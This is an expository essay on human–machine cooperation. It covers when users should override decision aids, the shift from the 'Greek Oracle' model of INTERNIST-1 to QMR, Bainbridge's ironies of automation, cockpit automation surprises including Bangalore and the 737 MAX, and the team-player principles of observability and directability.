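In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the machine is right 900 times. The user rejects half of the 100 wrong answers and is right in 70% of the cases they take over, which corrects 35 errors. If the user also rejects 10% of the correct answers, they get 27 of those 90 cases wrong, and the pair scores 90.8%, slightly better than the machine alone. If the user rejects 20% of the correct answers, they get 54 cases wrong, and the pair scores 88.1%, worse than the machine alone. The pair does worse than the machine once the user rejects more than about 13% of the correct answers.

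These figures are illustrative and probably overstate how well the user performs. They are based on the user being equally accurate after rejecting a right answer and after rejecting a wrong one. In practice, users often reject a correct answer because they already have a different one in mind, and the cases the machine gets wrong may also be hard for people.

A user's room for error in filtering the machine's answers depends heavily on their own ability. A user who is right in 90% of the cases they take over could reject up to half of the machine's correct answers before the pair did worse than the machine alone. For a user who is right in only half of those cases, the limit is below 6%. Inexperienced doctors therefore have the least room for error, even though they have the most to gain from a finished answer.

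The inequality treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in medicine some are worse than others. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for checking AI-assisted work that accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is. A checker should require more evidence before changing something when errors are rarer, but less when missing an error would do great harm. A doctor may therefore be right to reject more good answers than accuracy alone would justify, if accepting a wrong one would leave a dangerous infection untreated.

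The data Berger and colleagues collected allow a rough test with real people. Every choice was between two answers, so rejecting a wrong answer meant choosing the right one. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, but people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. On these averages, by keeping their own answers, people missed about 14 correct answers in every 100 cases and avoided about 10 errors. Always following the AI would have raised their score by three or four points. Results varied between tasks, and in some datasets people with AI advice did beat the AI.

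## Two views of a decision aid, as prosthesis and as instrument

When a machine gives people an answer and they can only accept it or keep their own, they often choose badly. A designer can respond by improving the machine's answer and persuading people to follow it, or by building an aid that helps them reach a better answer themselves. The designer's choice depends largely on what they think is wrong with people's unaided judgment.

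### Replacing an ability or extending it

On the prosthesis view, an aid replaces a human ability that its designer assumes is deficient, as an artificial leg replaces a missing one. On the instrument view, an aid is a tool that helps a competent person see and reason better, as a microscope helps a biologist. James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, posed the choice in the title of a 1987 article, *Cognitive aids in process environments: prostheses or tools?* Process environments are workplaces such as power stations and chemical plants, where operators supervise a continuous physical process.

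Woods and the psychologist Emilie Roth developed the contrast between prosthesis and instrument in the late 1980s. They regarded an expert system that delivers a diagnosis as a prosthesis, because its builders treat human reasoning as a defect that the machine should correct. They wanted designers to build instruments instead, for practitioners who know their work but have limited time, memory and attention.

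In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) draw on Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality to distinguish having limits from being deficient. Nobody can consider every alternative in a complex problem, so people use shortcuts that are sensible given what they know and how long they have. A program may also need shortcuts, because Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, can require exponentially more computation as a problem grows. This weakens the case for handing the whole problem to the machine, but it doesn't show that people's and machines' limits are equally severe. On the tasks where simple formulas outperformed clinicians, the clinicians' limits mattered more.

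Hollnagel drew a related distinction, using terms from the philosopher Don Ihde. In an embodiment relation, technology extends the person who acts through it, as a dentist feels a tooth through the tip of a probe. In a hermeneutic relation, technology interprets the world and the person reads its output. People then risk responding to the output and losing touch with what it represents. Woods and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, which is used in the operating room to estimate how much oxygen a patient's blood is carrying. The device can be unreliable when blood flow is poor, so a reading of 80% may mean that the patient is in danger or that the reading is false, and the anaesthetist needs other evidence to tell which.

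Hollnagel's distinction only partly matches the one between prostheses and instruments. Glasses make up for a deficiency, but they extend the wearer's sight and leave the wearer to decide where to look. A skilled anaesthetist uses an oximeter as an instrument even though it interprets the patient's condition. Woods and Roth's objection applies most clearly to an aid that interprets the evidence, draws the conclusion and leaves the person little to do except supply data.

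### Technicians and a troubleshooting program

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians using such an aid, an expert system, to diagnose faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed the search, and the technicians made the observations it requested and entered the results. Its builders assumed that it could solve the problem alone if it had the right data. Technicians who wanted to reason about the fault had to do so separately, because the question-and-answer dialogue gave them no way to enter their ideas.

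The work often departed from what the program's builders had expected. Some situations were beyond the program's competence, and others involved special conditions that its instructions did not cover. The instructions also left out details that technicians had to fill in from their own knowledge. Sometimes a technician made a mistake in carrying out a step and had to recover from it. If a technician measures the voltage at the wrong terminal and types in the result, for example, the program will reason correctly from a false reading, and only someone who knows roughly what the reading should have been is likely to notice.

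Technicians who passively followed the program tended to pursue unproductive lines of inquiry and were slower to find the fault, if they found it at all. Those who did better used their own knowledge of the device to judge whether the program was making progress, and intervened when it was not. Roth and colleagues concluded that treating the user as a data gatherer was inadequate even for getting the program's own method to work.

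Woods and colleagues later described this "prosthesis form of interaction" as very brittle when complications arose, meaning that the machine tends to fail abruptly in situations its designers did not foresee. They also pointed out that users can be blamed even when they are right to distrust the program's answer. If a technician sets the answer aside and then fails to find the fault alone, that will look like an error in hindsight, even though the program gave no help with the rest of the search.

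The study is good evidence that the technicians needed to think for themselves, but weaker evidence that taking an active part caused their success, because nobody assigned them at random to be active or passive. Those who knew the device best were probably the most willing to intervene. The study also covered only one expert system, which had faults. A better program would have left the path less often, so following it would have hurt the passive technicians less.

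Paper instructions caused similar trouble, so poor software was not the only cause. Woods and colleagues report that in both real and simulated accidents, some nuclear operators kept following written procedures after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the procedure no longer fitted but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect. An active user can therefore fail too, and needs to understand the plant well enough to depart from the instructions safely.

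One of their examples shows how a single missing cue can delay a diagnosis. In a pressurised-water reactor, radioactive water passes through thin tubes in a steam generator and heats clean water on the other side. If a tube breaks, radiation on the clean side usually reveals the fault at once. But a loss of electric power just before the break can cut off the flow that carries radiation to the sensors. The operators then see falling pressure and water level, which several other faults could also cause. The best remaining clue is an unusually high water level in one steam generator, which takes time to appear. Experienced crews took much longer to diagnose the fault without the radiation signal.

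If a program required the radiation reading, the operator would enter "none", and the program might rule out a broken tube. An operator who was reasoning about the fault might add that the sensors could not have detected anything, but one whose job was only to supply data would have no reason to. The crews' delay shows, however, that even experienced people find such a case hard.

In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, people assembling an electrical circuit made fewer mistakes when the instructions explained how each step related to the circuit's structure and function than when they had only a list of steps. People have to fill gaps even when following instructions, and the result suggests that they do this better with some idea of what the steps are for.

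### INTERNIST-1 and the "Greek Oracle"

Some builders of expert systems reached similar conclusions from their own experience. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, by Miller, Pople and Myers, describes a program meant to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN dealt with certain infections. Jack Myers, one of the leading diagnosticians in the United States, began the work at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople. Randolph Miller joined them in 1973 as a medical student.

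*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes the program's disease profiles. Each profile listed the findings that doctors had reliably reported in patients with the disease, about 85 on average. Every finding had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, indicating how strongly it suggested the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, indicating how often patients with the disease had it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1 and a frequency of 3, because alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice but roughly half of the patients who have it are jaundiced. A separate number indicated how important it was to explain the finding, whatever the disease.

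Writing a profile usually took two to four weeks of full-time work and involved reading between 50 and 250 journal articles. Work on the knowledge base took about 50 person-years over the life of the project.

Miller's *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994) describes the role that the original program gave its user. The program's designers pictured a physician who could not solve the case. The physician would give the program the patient's history, examination findings and test results, then answer its questions as a passive observer until it delivered the diagnosis. This "Greek Oracle" model closely matches the prosthesis view.

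A full consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The physician had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, which eventually grew to about 5,000 findings, then type in the patient's findings and wait. Only people with an account at a particular Stanford computer facility could run a case directly. When the group tested the program in 1982 on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it performed impressively but had clear gaps. For example, it could not properly represent the order in which symptoms appeared. A patient with appendicitis may have pain around the navel that moves to the lower right abdomen within hours, followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had lower right pain and fever for a long time before pain around the navel begins. The descriptions the program received of these two patients differed mainly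 in whether the pain was acute or chronic.

Pople set out to build programs that could handle time, anatomy and severity. These programs needed far more detailed knowledge of each disease, and the medical literature did not record much of it consistently. Myers said he had already spent ten years on the knowledge base and did not have another hundred years of work left in him. He and Miller chose to keep the existing knowledge and change what physicians could do with it.

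The result was Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) explained that they had changed their minds because they thought early developers, themselves included, had adopted an overambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this had contributed to physicians' limited acceptance of the programs. In a later history, Miller gave another reason for abandoning that model: few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. A physician who is stuck may need only one fact, or a reminder of a disease they have not considered, and can do the rest.

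QMR offered help at three levels, and the physician chose among them.

| Level | What the physician provides | What QMR returns |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic textbook | A question, such as which findings are most common in acute intermittent porphyria | The relevant part of the knowledge base, sorted to answer the question |
| Intermediate consultant | A few puzzling findings, such as fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell volume | A ranked list of diseases, or related sets of diseases, that fit them |
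| Full consultant | A complete case | A diagnostic consultation like INTERNIST-1's |

The four findings in the second row produced 135 possibilities, headed by subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. In another function, the physician named a suspected diagnosis, and QMR listed the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and others worth checking next. Most of these functions took a few seconds to a few minutes. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the new approach as "much more interactive and user-controlled".

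This history supports the instrument view, but less strongly than the title of Miller and Masarie's paper might suggest. INTERNIST-1 was slow and hard to access, which alone could have kept physicians away, as with MYCIN. Myers and Miller also had a practical reason to build a toolkit, because it let them reuse the knowledge they already had. Changing the model did not make any one program dominant. Miller agreed in 1994 that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, although many smaller ones had become commonplace. None of this evidence shows whether physicians diagnosed patients more accurately with QMR than with INTERNIST-1.

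William Clancey, who had reworked MYCIN's knowledge into a teaching program called NEOMYCIN, came to a similar view. In *Workflow Agents vs. Expert Systems*, Clancey, Sierhuis and Seah (2008) recall that by the late 1980s some researchers no longer thought of expertise as a set of rules that a program could take over. An expert also notices when a model does not fit the situation, and asks other people or gathers more information. A program that interprets a laboratory culture does only part of the work of a doctor caring for the patient.

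### How much skill an instrument demands

A list of 135 diseases is useful to a physician who can quickly dismiss most of them, but it might leave a medical student more confused than before. QMR's other functions also depend on the user knowing what to ask. A student who never suspects endocarditis will not ask QMR to criticise that diagnosis. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992), which favours systems that solve problems jointly with their users, acknowledges that the best division of roles may depend on the task and on the user's knowledge and goals.

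Whether people do better with an instrument or with a program's answers depends on their skill and on how many cases are unusual. In an invented example, a program gets 90% of routine cases right but only 20% of unusual ones. With a good instrument, a newcomer gets 60% of routine cases and 40% of unusual ones right, while a specialist gets 90% and 70%. If one case in ten is unusual, always following the program gives 83% accuracy, compared with 58% for the newcomer using the instrument and 88% for the specialist using it. The newcomer would do better to follow the program unless more than 60% of cases were unusual, while the specialist does better with the instrument if any cases are unusual.

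These figures don't measure learning. A newcomer who always follows the program may still have a newcomer's skill after five years, leaving nobody ready for the unusual cases. An instrument can help, since QMR could also generate realistic patients for trainees to diagnose. A real patient may reasonably prefer the 83% to the 58%, so practice on invented patients is a better way to train newcomers than withholding the program's answer in a real case.

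The instrument view also suggests that tools simply strengthen an ability people already have. McCarty (2019), in *cognitive prosthetics, expert systems*, points to a passage where the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins calls it commonplace to speak of technology as an "amplifier of cognitive abilities". Hutchins thought that tools more often change the task, so that people do it with different abilities. A shopping list, for example, lets people read instead of remember, without improving their memory. If he is right, an instrument can also let an old skill fade, and its designer needs to know which skills the new task requires.

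The labels "prosthesis" and "instrument" describe how someone uses an aid as well as how its designer built it, so the same system can be a prosthesis for one person and an instrument for another. QMR still contained a full consultant program, so a tired physician could enter a case and accept the first disease on the list. The technicians whom Roth and colleagues observed all had the same program, but some followed its instructions and others supervised it. Woods (1994) made the general point in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context* that practitioners adapt new machines to the demands of their work instead of using them as the designers intended.

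A program's design still affects whether it is easier to use as a prosthesis or as an instrument. The active technicians had to work around a program that had no way to take in their ideas, whereas a QMR user could ask the program about a suspected diagnosis directly. Time pressure, however, encourages use as a prosthesis, because accepting an answer is usually quicker than exploring a case.

A defender of the prosthesis view should concede that a program should not take over a whole task just because it is right more often than the user. The user may be weak at only one part of the task, as Miller found with physicians, and the other parts may include noticing when a case is outside the program's knowledge. If the program cannot recognise such cases reliably, someone else must, and that person needs a larger role than gathering data. The defender can still recommend a finished answer where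 unusual cases are rare or easy to recognise.

The instrument view assumes a competence that some users lack and that even a good instrument will not fully supply. Even experts can make a formula's answer worse by adjusting it. The technician study shows that passivity is harmful with an unreliable program, but not that it is equally harmful with one that seldom fails. Calling an aid an instrument does not show that people do better with it, so its designers should run the same kind of test that MYCIN's builders ran on its prescriptions, but with the user included.

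## Clumsy automation and automation surprises

In the 1980s researchers extended their criticism of answer-giving programs to automatic control, where the machine carries out its own decisions. A doctor who distrusts a program's diagnosis can ignore it, and nothing happens to the patient until someone acts, but a pilot may learn of an autopilot's bad decision only from what the plane does next. Researchers also had more to study in automatic control, because pilots and plant operators worked with automation every day, whereas few doctors had ever used MYCIN.

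### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, some very hard, and little support for any of them.

Two of these jobs are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without practice, so someone who has watched a machine for years may control the plant like a beginner when the machine fails. They will also know less about what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their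 shift to get a feel for it, but an operator facing an alarm may have only seconds.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier, since experiments had found that after about half an hour even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but this does not guarantee attention, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

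If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions by working them out again. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", which is too strong if it covers every kind of checking. She allowed for one kind when she wrote that operators could judge only whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. For example, a pilot who cannot recalculate the most economical descent can still see that the plane is too high.

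Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators, though a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Hollnagel and Dekker have since applied her idea to their own field, where the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation can also make a problem worse.

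The argument in Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's experiments, not all of which favoured manual control. Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when controlling a single process, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Pilots and the flight management computer

Earl Wiener, an American specialist in cockpit design, coined the term "clumsy automation" for automation that reduces work when work is light and adds to it when work is heavy. Suppose a flight computer saves a crew 20 minutes of work during a long cruise but adds two minutes of typing to a ten-minute approach. If the approach already required nine minutes of work, it now requires eleven, and the crew cannot finish in time. A designer who measured only total work would miss this problem, because the crew has 18 minutes less work overall.

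Wiener spent three years studying crews who flew the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners to replace most dials with computer screens. In his survey, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, about 55% of pilots with more than a year's experience on the plane agreed that its automation still surprised them.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300 to find out what the surprises were. The system can steer the plane along a route and control its climbs and descents. Pilots can type a whole flight path into it or use a separate panel to dial in single targets, such as an altitude. They also select a mode, which determines the system's goal and method. In one mode, for example, it holds a rate of climb the pilot has chosen. If the climb is so steep that the plane loses too much speed, the system automatically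 switches to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply. A short label on a display also changes, but the pilots, who did not ask for the new mode, may not be looking at it.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of this system. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of those who replied, 45% agreed that the system had modes and features they still did not understand. Experience seemed to help, because the figure was 54% among pilots flying their first computerised cockpit and 11% among the 19 who had flown one before.

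The pilots described 28 surprises in which a mode had changed without a command, and 38 involving how the system calculated climbs and descents. In one of these, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not correct the cruising altitude in the computer. The plane flew past the point where it should have started down, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the plane down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path.

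Another 54 reports arose because the airline was running three versions of the software, and pilots could not always enter the same data in the same way. Better management of software versions would have prevented many of these problems without a new theory of how people work with machines. Pilots who had been surprised may also have been more likely to reply.

For the second study, Sarter watched ten crews during 15 simulator training sessions. The crews learned routine operations quickly, but near the end of the course many still had trouble with unusual situations.

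The third study was an experiment with 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced in computerised cockpits and six finishing their training. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the trip around situations that had caused trouble in the earlier studies. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most struggled with questions like these:

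| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Say how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during the take-off run | 5 |
| Give the height at which the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once it has locked on to the runway's signals | 3 |

To answer the take-off question correctly, pilots had to include disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Three of them realised their mistake when asked about it, and two others said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who answered correctly did not know why the step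 was necessary.

Sarter and Woods also cut off the radio signal that guides a plane down to the runway. The display indicated this by removing some of its symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, although they were looking straight at the display.

The experiment shows that pilots averaging about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits could have serious gaps in their knowledge without realising it. One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The results do not measure how often pilots make mistakes in flight, because the trip concentrated rare difficulties into an hour and the pilots only described what they would do in the abandoned take-off. Sarter and Woods also did not compare these pilots with pilots in an older cockpit, who might have made different mistakes.

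### What is it doing, and why?

Wiener reported that pilots in automated cockpits most often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its users did not expect and cannot readily explain. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that surprises were most likely when a system acted without an immediate instruction, its users did not fully understand it, and its displays gave them little help. Crews usually noticed a problem from the plane's movements rather than its displays, which could leave them little time to recover.

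In 1990 an Airbus crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in India. According to Sarter and Woods, the plane had come within 200 feet of an altitude the crew had selected, and the automation had begun to level it off. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Because the plane was already leveling off, this also switched the automation to "open descent" mode, in which the engines idle and the plane keeps up its speed by losing height. In that mode the automation ignored altitude limits the crew had entered earlier. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to prevent the crash.

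Woods and Sarter call this kind of accident "going sour", because a small, recoverable problem grows through a series of misunderstandings between crew and automation. When they discussed such cases with designers, some replied that the equipment had "performed as designed" and that the pilots had behaved erratically. Both can be true of an accident like Bangalore, if the design lets the same action have different effects at different moments. Woods and Sarter wanted automation that pilots could see working and redirect, and did not want to shift the blame to designers. They admitted that such automation is hard to build. For example, an alarm that sounds whenever the automation does anything would soon be a nuisance.

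Experienced pilots also avoided trouble by learning when not to use the most automatic option. When Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots to join a particular course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the simpler panel, while five of the six trainees programmed the computer, which was slower and required them to look down.

### A new monitor in the operating room

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist, and Woods saw similar adjustments when a hospital introduced a computerised monitoring system for heart operations. The system combined measurements that anaesthetists had previously read from separate devices. Cook and Woods followed its use through 22 procedures and reported the results in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (1996). The system created new mental work, much of it at the busiest times, as Wiener's term would suggest.

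The anaesthetists responded by changing the system's settings and displays to suit their work, which Cook and Woods called system tailoring. For example, an anaesthetist might arrange the screen before surgery to avoid having to touch it later. Where they could not change the system enough, they changed how they worked to suit it, which Cook and Woods called task tailoring. An anaesthetist might, for instance, postpone a routine check to deal with the monitor.

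The makers of a clumsy device may never hear about its faults, partly because skilled people absorb the extra work, the operation goes well, and the device appears to have caused no trouble. But Cook and Woods watched the monitoring system while it was new, when any device is at its most awkward, and they did not set out to measure whether patients did better or worse. Their study is evidence about the anaesthetists' workload, and the monitor may still have been worth having.

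### The substitution myth

Designers often assume that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. When the flight computer took over steering, pilots had to learn its modes, type instructions into it, find the right page among its displays and keep track of what it was doing. They could also make a new kind of mistake, the mode error, in which someone does the right thing for one mode while the machine is in another.

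Woods and Sarter found that people expected spending on automation to reduce spending on training. Training managers said they did not have enough time to teach the new systems fully, so they taught pilots a basic set of modes and left them to learn the others on the job.

Calling substitution a "myth" overstates the case for some machines. Modern passenger lifts replaced their operators almost completely, because they do the whole job and passengers need to know only which button to press. Substitution fails when a machine does most of a job and leaves people to do the rest, especially if it hands over without warning. Woods and Sarter describe automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing until it can no longer do so, then leaves the crew with a plane that is already hard to control.

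### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a later version of the plane Sarter and Woods studied, had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It operated when pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps up. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could also act again after the pilots had countered it.

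A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In its final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a wrongly calibrated sensor had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Neither the plane's manuals nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and stop it with a procedure they already knew. The committee concluded that these assumptions were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines.

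The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in a 2019 safety report how Boeing's tests had missed this. Boeing had moved the tail in a simulator to see how pilots coped, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to find the cause amid all of these, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did with their alarms.

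The crew who flew the Lion Air plane the night before the crash encountered the same fault. They switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. This fits Woods and Sarter's explanation that such accidents are rare because skilled people usually stop them in time. It also means the outcome depended on whether a crew could diagnose a function they had never heard of.

The 737 MAX case combines a conventional engineering mistake with poor cooperation between people and machines. The mistake was making MCAS rely on a single sensor, and much of Boeing's repair was conventional too. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high, and cannot overpower the pilot's controls. But the original design passed its safety review partly because Boeing expected pilots to compensate for the mistake, an assumption about the joint system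 that nobody had properly tested.

### Average safety and rare failures

Flying became far safer during the decades when cockpits became automated. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety*, estimate that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Automation does not deserve all the credit, because engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training also improved. Still, anyone who believes that cockpit automation made flying more dangerous overall has to explain why the risk fell by a factor of about 40.

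The critics generally accepted that automation had benefits. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry described these benefits and doubted only that automation always made the whole system safer. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener acknowledged that the equipment was highly reliable, and Woods and Sarter agreed that it had improved safety.

The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety group, found that poor interaction between crews and automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. This percentage cannot show whether automation did more harm than good, because it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, which nobody counts. Suppose planes without automation have 20 accidents in ten million flights, and automation prevents 15 of them but causes two new ones.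 Automation has then caused two of the seven accidents that still happen, or 29%, even though it has cut the total by almost two thirds.

The fall from 20 accidents to seven is a reason to automate more, and the two new accidents are a reason to make the automation easier for crews to follow. Designers can do both unless a clearer design would fail to prevent some of the 15 accidents that automation prevents. The cockpit studies did not test whether it would.

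Everyday experience reveals little about the two new accidents. A pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has about a 0.3% chance of being in one, so almost every pilot can truthfully report that the automation has never put them in serious danger. Researchers therefore have to look for rare failures in accident reports or stage them in simulators, as Sarter and Woods did. They can learn from such studies how a failure happens and which pilots would be caught out, but not how often it will occur.

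## Machines as team players

A captain can follow a good copilot's work without much effort, because the copilot mentions anything unusual and does things differently when asked. Some researchers took this as a model for machines. In *Making intelligent systems team players*, Malin, Schreckenghost, Woods and colleagues (1991) evaluated NASA programs that help people detect and deal with equipment failures as they happen. They recommended that designers plan how a program and its users will interact as part of designing the program.

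In a follow-up paper, *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) distinguished the user interface (displays and controls) from the interaction (the activities and information that let people and programs coordinate). A program with a clear display could still fail its user, for example by switching from one explanation of a fault to another without indicating the change. The paper also described the user as one subsystem among several, meaning that designers had to ask what the person and the program each needed from the other. Despite the similar wording, this was not the view of people as components that Hollnagel and Woods had rejected.

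*ALLY* describes a computer assistant for operators of a simulated NASA satellite control centre. Its designers based it on a theory of how people cooperate. Operators performed as well with the program as with a human associate, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that a program can stand in for a human helper in a simulator, but it doesn't show that the program's teamwork was the reason. To test that, the designers would have needed a second program that had the same knowledge but only delivered answers.

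### Observability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. Observability is how well people can see what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how well they can redirect its work while it is under way. Christoffersen and Woods argued that many joint systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that lack both.

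A machine can be observable or directable without being both. A program that displays every step of its reasoning but accepts only a yes or no at the end is observable but not directable. A flight computer can be directable without being observable if it obeys each new command but silently deletes earlier ones.

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) describe a simulator study of such a flight computer by Sarter and Woods. The pilot has programmed an approach to one runway, including the altitude limits air traffic control set for the descent. Air traffic control then switches the plane to a parallel runway because some equipment has failed. A human copilot would know that the limits still apply. But when the pilot enters the new runway, the computer deletes them, and the only sign is that two indications disappear from the display. Of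 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and another 12 noticed too late to keep the plane within the limits. Only two recovered in time, so resourceful people do not always make up for a machine that doesn't clearly show what it has done.

### Four requirements of joint activity

Klein, Woods and their co-authors wanted to know what people do for each other that the flight computer did not do for its pilots. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation and added examples from relay races, road traffic and football coaching. They define a joint activity as one in which people intend to work together and each person's actions depend on what the others do, which excludes two musicians playing the same piece in separate rooms.

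Joint activity depends first on a usually unspoken agreement to work together, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. The partners agree to put aside some of their own short-term goals, to repair misunderstandings, and to tell each other before they drop out. Suppose Bob does not know the way home from a party and Alice offers to let him follow her car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid slipping through lights as they change. If a friend arranges the convoy instead, Bob may see Alice turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and leave without telling her. Alice will circle back to look for him.

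The partners must also be able to predict each other's actions, which is called mutual predictability. Drivers who have never met use brake lights and turn signals for this. A driver rushing someone to hospital may put on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect them to drive as usual.

Mutual directability means that partners can deliberately change one another's actions as conditions change. Klein and colleagues describe a case in which an airline dispatcher saw thunderstorms ahead of a flight from Dallas to Miami and, with the captain's agreement, rerouted it. The controllers for the next part of the flight then put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed they knew about the storms, but they did not have the full weather picture for that area. The plane had to circle south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through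 them to reach Miami.

The captain and the controllers had lost common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that partners share and keep up to date in order to coordinate. Klein and colleagues consider this kind of loss so frequent that they call it the "fundamental common ground breakdown". One partner wrongly believes the other knows something. The other does not know there is anything to ask about, and the first takes the lack of a question as confirmation.

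Common ground also lets people say very little and still be understood. A senior anaesthetist who returned to an operation remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast, and his junior colleague replied that this was better than slow. The senior doctor understood from this reply that the heart rate had dropped and that his colleague's treatment had raised it a little too high.

Showing everyone the same information does not guarantee common ground. During an army exercise, a commander saw an important event appear on a large shared display but could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he radioed to check. By Clark's account of conversation, he was right to check, because a message works only if the other person notices it, takes in its content, understands it and acts on it. Someone who acts on a message has probably understood it, but its appearance on a screen is no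 evidence that anyone has read it.

The examples in which people misunderstood each other show that human teams are an imperfect standard for machines. A machine that coordinated as well as the captain and the controllers would still let some planes fly into storms.

### Ten challenges and an iced wing

Later in 2004 the group turned these requirements into ten challenges for designers of machines. The table groups the challenges by the requirement each mainly serves and applies them to Woods and Sarter's case of automation that silently compensates for ice on a wing.

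| Requirement | Challenges for the machine | What a good partner would do as ice builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Keep to the agreement to work together; help to limit the cost of coordinating | Warn the crew well before giving up control, but not about every small correction |
| Mutual predictability | Act predictably; make its status and intentions obvious | Show how much correction it is applying and how close it is to its limit |
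| Mutual directability | Accept redirection; negotiate goals; plan in a way that people can take part in | Let the crew choose between holding altitude and holding speed, and keep the wings level while they leave the cloud |
| Common ground | Model its partners' intentions and actions; interpret their signals; help to manage attention | Recognise that the crew have not reacted, and draw their attention to the problem when they can spare it |

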